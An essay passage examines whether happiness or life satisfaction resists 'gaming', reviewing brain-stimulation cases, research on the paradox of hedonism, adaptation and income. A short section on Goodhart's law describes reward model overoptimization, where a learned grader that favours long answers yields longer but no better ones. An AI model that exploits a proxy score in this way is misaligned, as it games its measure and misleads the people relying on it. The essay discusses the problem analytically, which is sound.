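When a woman with chronic pain stimulated her own brain, she seems to have felt some pleasure and a strong desire for more, but little enthusiasm for the result. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports that the 48-year-old used an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and found that it also produced erotic sensations, though never orgasm. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and tampered with the device to get more current. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. The stimulation also disturbed her heart rhythm, and Portenoy and colleagues found that it weakened and numbed the left side of her body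 while it was on.

According to *The Erotic Button*, a later retelling of the case, she called the feeling "pleasant discomfort". At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but soon demanded it back. During the last two years that the doctors describe, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive. She had mixed feelings about the stimulation at best, and although she could tell that something was wrong, this did not stop her for long.

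Lone Frank's *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, in Nautilus, describes the other patient, a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. After the patient got a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
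|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | about normal | about normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. This was probably more than wanting, since he was describing how he felt and did not have to press anything. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts. The next day he said he felt fine but asked for a higher setting, saying he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that he should leave room for his mood to go up and down. The patient gave in, came to check-ups for a while, and then stopped coming.

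Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins wrote up the case in 2012 and compared the stimulator to a pacemaker, which patients don't get to set for themselves. Frank replies that few people understand their own heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Synofzik and his colleagues found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make healthy people happier, but they did object to the risk of severe harm, the lack of evidence that anyone would benefit, and the cost. Frank puts that at $20,000 for the device and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care.

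The man knew exactly where his happiness came from because he had felt it change as Synofzik turned up the voltage. Knowing this did not spoil the feeling or stop him from wanting more, as one would expect of a feeling. This case does not test the awareness claim, because Synofzik's scales did not cover how the man judged his life.

It is also unclear how many people would react as he did. In 2008 Schlaepfer and colleagues described depressed patients with electrodes in the same nucleus. The patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. When it came on, one man mentioned he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again.

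These reports cover single patients or very small groups, and doctors are more likely to write up someone who overuses a stimulator than someone who uses it as directed. All the patients were ill, so part of what they enjoyed may have been relief from pain or anxiety, which a healthy person would not feel. Apart from ratings like Synofzik's, most of the evidence is doctors' descriptions of what patients did and said.

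### Stimulation as a treatment for depression

Treating depression is a more hopeful use of the technique, and it mostly produces less euphoria. In 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano began stimulating area 25, a small part of the cortex that is active when people feel sad. Their first patient felt a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first green shoots after a long winter. It stopped as soon as they switched off the current. Among patients who improved for longer, the change came gradually over months and, Mayberg told Nautilus, had nothing to do with euphoria. One woman who used to have a drinking problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, until Mayberg explained that the treatment wouldn't make her feel that way.

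Mayberg sees depression as a kind of psychological pain, and her job as bringing patients "from minus 10 to 0", after which the rest is up to them. Schlaepfer thinks the main symptom is an inability to feel pleasure, so he stimulates the reward system directly, at a bundle of fibres called the medial forebrain bundle. Mayberg predicts that this will lead patients to demand more and more current. Schlaepfer answers that he has never seen even mild mania in these patients, and that too much current only makes them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

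Whichever of them is right about depression, neither treatment is much like gaming. A patient who can enjoy things again still has to find something to enjoy. If she becomes more satisfied with her life, it may be because she now sees her friends and goes bowling. Low mood may also have made her judge her life too harshly, in which case the electrode would have raised her satisfaction directly and made her judgment more accurate.

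A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with her stimulator even though it had not improved her symptoms. She presumably knew this and welcomed the effect anyway. Her case counts a little against the awareness claim, although being pleased with a treatment is not the same as being satisfied with life.

### Is tolerance a fixed limit?

When people use a drug repeatedly, the same dose has less effect, which is called *tolerance*. Constant stimulation makes the brain's opioid system less responsive, so the pleasure shrinks, and a user who stops can feel worse than before they started. According to Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated use can also make the dopamine system more sensitive, so that people crave a drug more while enjoying it less.

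Whether directly produced pleasure lasts matters for choosing between happiness and satisfaction as targets. If every direct way of producing pleasure wore off, people could game their happiness for a short time but not for a lifetime. Happiness would then have its own safeguard against gaming, as the awareness claim is supposed to provide for satisfaction.

In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) argues that the safeguard is only an accident of how human brains evolved. He describes tolerance and withdrawal as two feedback loops that pull mood back towards its usual level, where it also tends to return after good and bad events. He thinks drugs such as amphetamines and the usual opioids are hopeless for achieving lasting happiness because nobody can yet control these loops. But he claims that electrodes in the nucleus accumbens bypass tolerance, so the bliss does not fade.

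The evidence for that claim is weak. Some of Olds's rats kept pressing at the same rate for months, but this shows only that they still wanted the current. The pleasure could have faded without anyone noticing. Portenoy's patient tampered with her device to get more stimulation, which might have been a sign of tolerance or of stronger craving. Gómez-Emilsson also says that people who already feel good can leave the button alone. If so, a healthy user might fare better than Portenoy's patient did, though nearly all the known cases are people who felt terrible to begin with.

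He proposes redesigning the loops. He divides euphoria into a fast kind, like that of stimulants or exercise, a slow kind, like that of opioids or a hug, and a spiritual kind, which he associates with philosophy, meditation and psychedelics. In a redesigned brain, enjoying one kind would make it less available and another kind easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, are full of energy in the morning, creative and mystical in the afternoon, and blissfully relaxed at night. They never crave the state they have just left, because the next one is more attractive.

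Nobody knows how to build this, and Gómez-Emilsson expects it to take billions of dollars of research. Still, tolerance looks more like a problem engineering could solve than a law of nature. The best reason for thinking so is that some people are born cheerful and enjoy life most of the time. Whatever keeps their mood up does not wear off or make them seek pleasure compulsively.

However, Leona and Link would not be a clear case of happiness without a good life. Gómez-Emilsson wants his wireheads to see the world accurately, keep learning, and do things other people find useful, partly because he expects they would otherwise lose out to people who care less about feeling good. His couple have work and friends, and they chose their new brains knowing what the effects would be. A version that kept only the bliss would be a much better example of hedonic hacking and would probably be easier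 to build.

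## Does trying to be happy make people less happy?

Philosophers have long suspected that people who pursue pleasure too single-mindedly end up with less of it than people who pursue something else. They call this the *paradox of hedonism*. If it held for every way of aiming at happiness, happiness would be hard to game, because anyone who aimed at it would fail to get it.

### Mill, Sidgwick and three explanations

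John Stuart Mill described the paradox in his *Autobiography* (1873). At twenty, having been raised to reform the world, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a long depression. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote. He later decided that people become happy only by caring about something other than their own happiness, such as an art or the happiness of others.

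Henry Sidgwick, who named the paradox in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), stated it more cautiously. He thought someone who wants as much pleasure as possible should "to some extent put it out of sight" and aim at other things, but he did not think pursuing pleasure was futile. Mill and Sidgwick were both hedonists about what is good, and neither gave up hedonism because of the paradox.

There are at least three explanations of why trying to be happy might backfire. One is that asking yourself how you feel takes your attention off whatever was making you feel good. People absorbed in a difficult task often say afterwards that they felt wonderful, although they were too busy to notice at the time.

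Another explanation is that people who badly want to be happy set a high standard and feel disappointed when they miss it. *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (Mauss, Tamir and colleagues, 2011) compares this with wanting good grades. A student can get high marks and still be disappointed with them, but a person's disappointment with how happy they feel makes them less happy.

Finally, some pleasures may come only to people who care about something other than pleasure. Winning at chess is fun mainly for people who want to win. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, imagine someone who goes to a concert to become happy instead of to hear the music. They suspect that this person will enjoy the concert less, because psychologists have found that paying people to do something they like can make it less appealing.

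The explanations suggest different remedies. If the trouble is attention, people can want happiness as much as they like, as long as they don't keep checking whether they have it. If it is disappointment, they should expect less. If it is a lack of caring about other things, they have to start wanting something else for its own sake, which is hard to do on purpose.

### By-products and self-defeating theories

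In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term "states that are essentially by-products" for things that people can't get by trying for them directly. For example, an insomniac who concentrates on falling asleep stays awake, because concentrating helps keep people awake. People also can't act naturally, forget an insult or believe something just by deciding to.

Happiness only partly fits Elster's description of states that arise only as by-products of pursuing something else. A hot bath is pleasant even for someone who takes it purely for pleasure. The joy of discovery fits better, because it seems to require having wanted to know the answer. Even by-product states may be reachable indirectly. An insomniac, for example, can take a sleeping pill, which works without further effort. Elster's point is about what people can achieve by trying, so it leaves open whether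 drugs could produce these states.

Even if the paradox is real, it wouldn't show that hedonism is false, as the philosopher Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit calls a theory *indirectly self-defeating* if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. In his example, Kate is a hedonist and a writer whose strongest desire is to write the best books she can. She often works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed for a while, so she would be happier if she worked a bit less. But she would work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then she would find the work boring and be less happy overall.

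Kate therefore does better, by the hedonist's own standard, if she isn't always trying to be happy. Like Crisp, Parfit thinks hedonists can accept this, because they can recommend caring about other things. A self-defeating theory may still be right about what is good, even if it is a bad thing to have in mind all day. Buscicchi reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing the philosophy and the psychology, and calls the paradox a "contingent practical problem". The paradox of hedonism thus gives no support to the premise that happiness can be produced without a good life. It matters only for whether it is sensible to aim at happiness, which depends on what happens when people try.

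### Experiments on trying to be happy

In one of the first experiments, Schooler and colleagues played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which they chose because its discords are neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant. Some people just listened. Others tried to feel as happy as they could, moved a slider throughout to show how happy they were, or did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after. Trying to be happy lowered people's mood compared with just listening. Using the slider lowered their happiness, both on a nine-point scale and on a cartoon face they could adjust from a frown to a smile.

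The slider result fits the attention explanation, but Schooler and colleagues offer another. People who only listened may have assumed afterwards that they must be feeling better, since they had just heard music. Those with sliders had been tracking how they felt, which may have made their reports more accurate without making them less happy.

The same team asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999 and later asked how the night had gone. It disappointed 83% of them. On a ten-point scale, people who had planned a big party enjoyed the night 2.4 points less than they had expected. The gap was 1.6 points for those who had planned a small party and 0.9 for those who had not planned to celebrate.

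This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expect more can be more disappointed even when they enjoy themselves just as much. In the team's analysis, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points of extra disappointment. That leaves 0.18 points of extra enjoyment, so people with high hopes had a slightly better night, if anything. The result for preparation is harder to dismiss, because among people with equal hopes, those who planned to spend more time getting ready enjoyed themselves less.

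Mauss and colleagues tested the disappointment explanation in two studies. In the first, 59 women in Denver completed a seven-item questionnaire on how much they valued happiness, with items such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". Among women with little stress in their lives, those who scored one standard deviation higher on valuing happiness scored about 0.75 standard deviations lower on their balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling and 0.6 standard deviations lower on life satisfaction. Among women under a lot of stress, valuing happiness made almost no difference. Mauss and colleagues had predicted this, since people with real troubles can blame those troubles for how they feel.

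A survey can't show what causes what, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 69 young women. Half read a fake newspaper article claiming that the happier people can make themselves feel, the more successful, healthy and popular they become. The others read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film clip, either of a figure skater winning a gold medal or of a husband coming home to an empty house after his wife's sudden death.

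The happiness article made no clear difference to those who saw the sad clip. Among women who saw the skater, those who had read it felt worse, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations. They also rated two abstract shapes lower, an indirect measure of mood. They were more disappointed with how they felt, averaging 3.1 on a nine-point scale against 1.7 in the other group, and this disappointment could statistically account for the difference in reported feelings.

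An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large for one paragraph of reading. However, only 35 women saw the skater, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The evidence about disappointment is even weaker, because the link between disappointment and the article only just reached statistical significance. Disappointment also did not account for the ratings of the shapes. Mauss and colleagues suggest that women who had read about happiness may also have been watching their own feelings, which would make attention a possible explanation again.

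### When trying helped

Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon thought the earlier result was due to the choice of music, because it is hard to cheer yourself up with Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. Their paper *Trying to be happier really can work* (2013) reports an experiment in which 167 people listened for twelve minutes to either that piece or a cheerful section of Aaron Copland's *Rodeo*. Half of each group tried to improve their mood, and the other half were told not to. People who tried while listening to Copland ended up in a better mood than any of the others.

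In a second experiment, 68 people came to a laboratory five times over two weeks and listened to music they had picked from a list. Those who tried to become happier did so, while those who concentrated on the music did not. One would expect the opposite from Schooler's example of the concertgoer.

Jarrett (2013), in *Can you will yourself happier?*, has some reasonable doubts about Ferguson and Sheldon's experiments. In the first, they did not measure mood before the music, so they could not show that it had changed. In the second, the people who concentrated on the music were slightly happier than the others both at the start and at the end, and may have had less room to improve. The comparison groups are also a little odd, because telling people not to try to cheer up might itself put them off the music.

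Still, these results are evidence against the idea that trying always backfires. Mauss and colleagues found harm in a cheerful situation, whereas Ferguson and Sheldon found a benefit in one. This may be because the fake article did more than get people to try. It claimed that unusually happy people do better in life, which could make readers worry about whether they are happy enough.

### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

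Worry does seem to be the important part. In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) found that the questionnaire on valuing happiness mixes items about wanting happiness with items about worrying over it, such as "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me". Another item was about wishing to be happier than one generally is, which unhappy people will tend to agree with however much they value happiness. The researchers dropped that item, wrote two new ones about worry, and gave the revised questionnaire to three samples totalling 772 people.

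Wanting happiness had no reliable connection with how people were doing, but people who worried more about their happiness were less satisfied with their lives and had more symptoms of depression. In the two samples that the team followed up, this was still true six months later. Among people who worried equally, those who wanted happiness more were better off. Diary entries suggested that worry was linked to lower wellbeing partly because people who worried about their happiness tended to feel bad about their own feelings during pleasant events.

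This supports a narrower form of the disappointment explanation. Two people at a birthday party may both wish they were happier, but only one of them takes this as a sign that something is wrong. However, the findings are correlations, and existing depression could explain them. Depressed people have good reason to worry about their happiness, and they are often still depressed six months later.

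### Time and self-control

Trying to be happy may also make people feel short of time. Kim and Maglio (2018), in *Vanishing time in the pursuit of happiness*, argue that this happens because people expect to have to keep chasing happiness. In one study, 117 students watched either a dull film about building a bridge or a Mr. Bean comedy. Students who tried to feel happy during the bridge film agreed more strongly that time was slipping away than those who did not try (6.7 against 5.5 on a nine-point scale). Trying made no clear difference during Mr. Bean. In another study, with 319 people, those who read that happiness takes very little time felt less rushed than the rest, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

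Kim and Maglio then asked 96 people to list either ten things that could make them happier or ten things that showed they were already happy. The first group felt more pressed for time and scored 4.4 on a seven-point scale that averaged their current happiness and their satisfaction with life. The second group scored 5.1. But the study had no neutral group, and listing ten signs that you are happy probably cheers you up, so the difference need not mean that seeking happiness made anyone feel worse.

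Their more recent paper, *Happiness depletes me* (2025), claims that seeking happiness uses up self-control. Dolan (2025), in *Unraveling the happiness paradox*, describes its four studies. In a survey of 532 people, those who scored higher on the questionnaire about valuing happiness reported less self-control. Among another 369, high scorers spent less time ranking things to buy. The researchers showed 36 passers-by an advertisement, with or without the word "happiness" in it, and offered them chocolates to taste. Those who had seen the word ate more. Finally, 188 people chose between pairs of everyday products, some picking what would make them happier and others what most accurately matched their preferences. Those who chose for happiness gave up sooner on a set of anagrams.

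None of this is very convincing. The two surveys used the questionnaire that Zerwas and colleagues had found to mix wanting happiness with worrying about it. The chocolate experiment had only 36 participants, and people thinking about happiness might eat more chocolate because they enjoy it, not because they have used up their self-control. The theory that self-control is a resource people use up has also generally done badly in tests. When 23 laboratories tested it together on more than 2,000 people in 2016, they found an effect close to zero.

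### What has replicated

The best-replicated finding is that people who score high on the original questionnaire tend to be less satisfied and more depressed, at least in some Western samples. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness* (Hansenne, 2021) found this again among 683 French-speaking Belgians. The correlation with life satisfaction was only −0.15, far weaker than Mauss and colleagues found among their least stressed women.

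The link between pursuing happiness and wellbeing also varies from place to place. Ford, Dmitrieva and colleagues (2015), in *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being*, gave the questionnaire to people in four parts of the world. High scorers tended to have lower wellbeing in the United States (a correlation of −0.26) and higher wellbeing in Russia (0.31) and East Asia (0.25). There was no clear relationship in Germany. One possible reason is that people in Russia and East Asia were more likely to look for happiness in the company of others, for example by visiting family, which gives them less occasion to inspect their own mood.

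Even in a Western country, however, the largest study found that people who valued happiness more were generally more satisfied and felt better. *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?* (Huang, 2024) used surveys from 2019 to 2023 in which 8,331 Dutch adults rated how important happiness was as a guiding principle in their lives. When someone came to value happiness more than they usually did, their satisfaction a year later was unchanged, and they had more of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The surveys measured wanting happiness but not worrying about it, so these results agree fairly well with those of Zerwas and colleagues.

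The experimental evidence is weaker. Later researchers have mostly repeated the correlation, not the film experiment, and studies of trying to be happy while listening to music have had mixed results. *Learning From Older Adults* (2025), a journal article on why people who pursue happiness so often fail, describes the mechanisms as still "elusive". For now, it seems reasonable to believe that people who worry about their happiness tend to be less happy, and that the worrying probably contributes to this. There is little reason to think that merely wanting to be happy does any harm.

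### Does pursuing satisfaction work better?

None of these experiments asked people to try to be satisfied with their lives, so we have to infer from the three explanations what would happen if they did. Attention should be less of a problem for satisfaction, because a person can review their life once a year and not think about it in between, whereas monitoring feelings means repeatedly interrupting them.

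Disappointment is a bigger threat to satisfaction than to happiness. Judging your life means comparing it with some standard, so raising the standard lowers your satisfaction even if nothing else changes. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz followed 548 final-year students at 11 colleges as they looked for jobs. They used a questionnaire to separate *maximisers*, who look for the best option, from *satisficers*, who stop at one that is good enough. The maximisers found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher, but they were less satisfied with those jobs and felt worse throughout the search. The researchers attributed this partly to maximisers dwelling on options they did not have, and partly to them relying more on outside information, such as other people's advice.

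The students were trying to get the best job rather than to be satisfied, and their satisfaction was with a job rather than a whole life. The maximisers may also have had good reason to be less satisfied, since a job that pays 20% more might come with longer hours or worse colleagues. But if their jobs really were better, they were less satisfied despite being better off. Someone who wanted only to be satisfied would have done better to search less and settle for a lower salary.

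Satisfaction also depends on caring about something other than satisfaction. Finishing a novel is satisfying if you wanted to write a good one. A person who wrote it only to feel satisfied with their life might wonder afterward why they bothered. Kate would have the same difficulty if she aimed for satisfaction instead of happiness.

People who pursue satisfaction may still have a practical advantage because they are more likely to work on their marriage or career than on their mood, but people can pursue happiness this way too. Hansenne also asked the Belgians how much they planned their days around things they expected to enjoy. Those who did this more were happier and more satisfied, and the link was stronger when he compared people who valued happiness equally. Hansenne notes that happy people may just have more freedom to plan pleasant days. Even so, what people do to become happy seems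 to matter more than whether they call their aim happiness or satisfaction.

### Drugs and devices that need no trying

The attention explanation hardly applies to a drug or an electrode. Someone listening to Copland has to follow the music to enjoy it, but an opioid works whether or not its user is thinking about it. Checking one's mood doesn't seem to stop such pleasure either. Synofzik's patient had to rate his happiness at every voltage, and his ratings still reached 10.

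These methods can disappoint the people who use them, but not reliably. The woman who went home after her operation and waited to feel intoxicated was expecting something Mayberg's treatment doesn't provide. A user with high hopes may be let down by a weak drug. But a strong enough drug would presumably remove disappointment along with other unpleasant feelings.

Some pleasures depend on caring about something else, so a device can't give someone the pleasure of winning at chess if they don't care about chess. It might still give them a feeling that is just as pleasant, which is enough for someone who only wants to raise happiness. A user could later lose interest in everything else, as Portenoy's patient did when she neglected her family. They would then lose the pleasures that depended on caring about those things, and the device would have to make up the difference. Users also needn't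 feel short of time, since swallowing a pill takes a few seconds.

Even these limits mostly disappear when someone else does the gaming. Suppose a company secretly puts a mild euphoriant in its office coffee. The staff feel better after drinking it, but they aren't trying to be happy, so they don't monitor their mood or hold it to a high standard, and they care about their work as much as before.

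## What causes satisfaction with life, and is that cause hard to fake?

An opioid or an electrode can make someone feel good however their life is going. According to the shared-cause claim, satisfaction is harder to produce this way, because whatever makes people satisfied also tends to make their lives go well. How well this protects satisfaction against gaming depends on what the cause is.

Satisfaction with life may have many causes at once. On what psychologists call the *bottom-up* view, people judge their lives by roughly adding up how well they are doing in areas such as health, money, work and company. If this view is right, faking the judgement would require faking most of these, because changing just one would have little effect.

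Satisfaction and happiness could instead both come from one underlying factor. Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, a 2025 draft essay, describes a proposal by the psychologists Busseri and Erb that a general sense of wellbeing shapes both how people feel and how they judge their lives. That would make satisfaction easier to fake, because anyone who could act on this general sense would raise happiness and satisfaction together, without improving anyone's health or finding them a job.

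### Why a shared cause is not enough

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of at least four ways Goodhart's law can take hold. The most relevant here is *causal Goodhart*. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in this case a measure is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it, so acting on the measure may not advance the goal.

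*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from the training of language models. Suppose longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be both long and good. A program that learns to grade answers may give longer ones higher scores. If developers then select the answers it scores highest, they get longer answers that are no more informative.

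Satisfaction may be like the length of the answers. A good job improves someone's life and also makes them more satisfied, so the two rise together when people find good jobs. A drug that made people satisfied would not give them good jobs. The correlation between satisfaction and a good life could be perfect until someone invents such a drug, so we could not tell from the correlation that it would later fail.

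Happiness shares causes with a good life too, since health, friends and interesting work all make people feel good. But people can also feel good by taking drugs, so having a shared cause can't be what makes satisfaction the better target. The argument also depends on satisfaction being hard to raise in other ways.

### The price of gaming

An invented example makes this clearer. An official has a budget of 12 and wants to raise a score as much as possible. The score has two parts:

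score = conditions of life + direct lever

Only the conditions count as wellbeing, and each unit of them costs 4. The official doesn't care how the score rises, so they spend the whole budget on whichever part is cheaper.

| Target | Cost of the lever | What the official buys | Rise in score | Rise in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 | 12 units of lever | 12 | 0 |
| Satisfaction | 6 | 3 units of conditions | 3 | 3 |
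| Satisfaction, with better technology | 3 | 4 units of lever | 4 | 0 |

With happiness as the target, the official hands out pills and reports a large rise in the score. With satisfaction as the target, the lever costs more than improving conditions does, so the official has to improve people's lives, and the score rises by much less. But nothing about satisfaction guarantees this. If technology cuts the cost of the lever from 6 to 3, the official stops improving lives and the score rises by 4 instead of 3, so anyone who looked only at the score would think the new policy was better.

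So robustness depends on how hard tampering is compared with actually improving people's lives, and it can disappear even if satisfaction and its normal causes stay the same. Researchers can set the difficulty of tampering in experiments with artificial agents, but they have to estimate it for people.

The example is simpler than life in at least two ways. Its lever never runs out, though real ones often do, and it does no harm. Portenoy's patient neglected her family while she turned up her stimulator, so in her case the lever made the conditions worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Averages are therefore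 not fully reassuring. Even if satisfaction tracked people's lives well in nearly every case, someone determined to raise the score would look for the exceptions.

### Marriage, divorce and losing a job

If satisfaction depends on the conditions of life, it should change when they do. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of 188 publications that followed 65,911 people through events such as marriage, divorce, childbirth, bereavement, unemployment and retirement. For most events, the effect on how people judged their lives was stronger and more consistent across samples than the effect on how they felt. *A Lifespan Perspective on Subjective Well-Being* points out that feelings also generally returned to normal sooner.

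Unemployment is the clearest case. *The Emotional Timeline of Unemployment*, which uses a long-running German survey, reports that people who lost their jobs became less satisfied with their lives and did not get used to it. They were also sad and anxious more often, but those changes did not last as long. Lawes et al., in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, found that becoming unemployed had no immediate effect on people's feelings.

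This is good evidence that satisfaction responds to something real that feelings can miss. Whether that makes satisfaction a better indicator of wellbeing depends partly on what wellbeing is. A hedonist could say that unemployed people who feel much as they did before are not much worse off, and that they are dissatisfied because society looks down on people without jobs. That would fit Kahneman's remark about social yardsticks. But stigma seems unlikely to be the only cause of their dissatisfaction, since losing a job also means losing money and security.

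People do get used to many changes, which psychologists call *adaptation*. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, set out a formula by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein for how this works. People compare their situation with an adaptation level, which is roughly what they are used to, and the level moves:

new level = *a* × last situation + (1 − *a*) × last level

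The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and someone's situation improves from 5 to 7 and stays there. In the first year they are 2 points above what they are used to. In the second year they are used to 6, so they are only 1 point above it, and in the third year they are half a point above. Frederick and Loewenstein add a constant for things that feel good or bad no matter how used to them people are, so adaptation need not be complete.

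Psychologists long thought that major life events nearly always affect happiness only temporarily, but a 1978 study they often cited is weak evidence for this. It found that lottery winners were not significantly happier than other people, and that paralysed accident victims were less unhappy than one might expect. But it included only 22 winners, 29 accident victims and 22 people for comparison, and nobody had measured their happiness beforehand. The accident victims were also less happy than the comparison group by 0.75 standard deviations, which is a large difference.

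Better studies question the same people before and after an event. Luhmann and Intelisano report that, on average, people adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years and to being widowed more slowly, while the effects of unemployment and disability tend to last. The result for marriage is open to doubt. When researchers compared people who married with similar people who did not, both groups became less satisfied as they got older, but those who married stayed more satisfied than the others. Their satisfaction had returned to its old level, but without marriage it would have fallen below that level.

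Adaptation makes honest improvement a more expensive way to raise a score. Suppose that people in the example adapt to half of every improvement. Their lives are still better, but each lasting point on the score now costs the official 8 instead of 4, so a lever that costs 6 becomes the cheaper option. Feelings adapt faster than judgements, so this should be a bigger problem for happiness than for satisfaction. Levers can also wear off, as drugs do when people develop tolerance.

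### Work, health and relationships

Researchers can also test the bottom-up view by asking people how satisfied they are with particular parts of their lives. Prati (2025) did this in *The Relationship Between Global and Domain‐Specific Evaluations of Life Satisfaction*, using data on 25,181 people in Switzerland. Someone who was one point more satisfied with their personal relationships, on a scale from 0 to 10, was about 0.10 points more satisfied with life a year later, after Prati adjusted for the other areas. The figure was 0.09 for finances, 0.07 for health and 0.05 for work. For free time it was 0.02, which could easily be chance.

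These numbers are small, as one would expect if satisfaction has many causes. Faking only one of those causes would do little to raise satisfaction.

However, Prati found that the influence also seems to run the other way. People who were one point more satisfied with life as a whole were later more satisfied with their finances (by 0.38 points), their health (0.25), their work and relationships (0.21 each) and their free time (0.14). A point may not mean quite the same on the two kinds of question, so these figures don't show that overall satisfaction influences the separate areas more than they influence it. But overall satisfaction clearly predicts later satisfaction with each area, and this makes gaming harder to detect. If a drug made people more satisfied with life overall, they might well rate their health and finances more highly too, and an official who asked about each area as a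 check would find that those ratings had also risen.

A person can be satisfied with their health while a tumour is growing, so life satisfaction is linked less strongly to people's actual conditions than to their satisfaction with those conditions.

Averages may hide large differences between people. In *Towards a personalised happiness approach to capturing change in satisfaction*, the psychologist Emorie Beck and three colleagues looked at how each person's satisfaction with parts of life and with life as a whole were linked over the years. They had data on 40,074 people in Germany, Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Australia, some of whom had taken part for 33 years. Between 41% and 51% showed mainly one-way links, either from the parts to the whole (bottom-up) or from the whole to the parts (top-down). Another 19% to 26% showed links in both directions. UC Davis' *The Secret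 to Happiness Lies Within You, Or Society* quotes Beck as saying that there were four roughly equal groups: bottom-up, top-down, both and unclear.

If so, the bottom-up part of the shared-cause claim holds for about half of people. For the rest, an official could improve their housing and pay and see little change in the score, so even a costly way of raising the score by other means would look attractive. I would not put much weight on the exact shares, because thirty answers from one person are not many for working out what causes what. The team doesn't either, and says that real patterns are hard to tell from random error.

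### Money

Research on income once seemed to show that satisfaction keeps responding to circumstances after happiness has stopped doing so. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a Gallup survey of Americans. Above about $75,000 a year, people with higher incomes felt no better from day to day, but, as *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* notes, they still rated their lives more highly.

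The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth got a different result in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021). He prompted people on their smartphones to say how they felt at that moment and collected more than a million reports. Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain, both below and above $80,000.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as a referee. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, found that both had been partly right. Happiness levels off at an income of around $100,000, but only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. For people in the middle it keeps rising steadily, and among the happiest 30% it rises faster above $100,000 than below. The older survey missed this because it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt enjoyment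 during a lot of the previous day. Most people say yes to these, so the answers separate the miserable from everyone else but not the fairly happy from the very happy.

*Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, also found that people's everyday feelings tended to improve along with their satisfaction as countries grew richer. It suggests that earlier researchers found so little improvement in feelings because their measures of feeling were poor. Some of satisfaction's apparent advantage therefore came from the satisfaction question having eleven possible answers, while the questions about feelings had two.

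The effect of income on happiness is small. On Killingsworth's 100-point scale, the typical person in a household with $250,000 a year was only about five points happier than the typical person in one with $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. Curing a headache does make people better off, so it isn't gaming. But a government that paid for happiness by the point would soon notice that curing headaches is much cheaper than quadrupling incomes.

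### Temperament

Some people would be more satisfied than others with the same life. Luhmann and Intelisano report that, on average across studies, genetic differences account for 30% to 40% of the variation between people in measured happiness and satisfaction. For people's long-run levels, the estimates range from 70% to 95%. Two researchers concluded in 1996 that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller.

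That does not follow. Identical twins differ in how satisfied they are, and about a fifth of people in long-running surveys become lastingly more or less satisfied. Genes can also affect satisfaction through the conditions of life. More good things tend to happen to outgoing people, perhaps because they meet more people, and a shy person with the same friends might be just as satisfied. If genes work this way, high heritability is compatible with the shared-cause claim.

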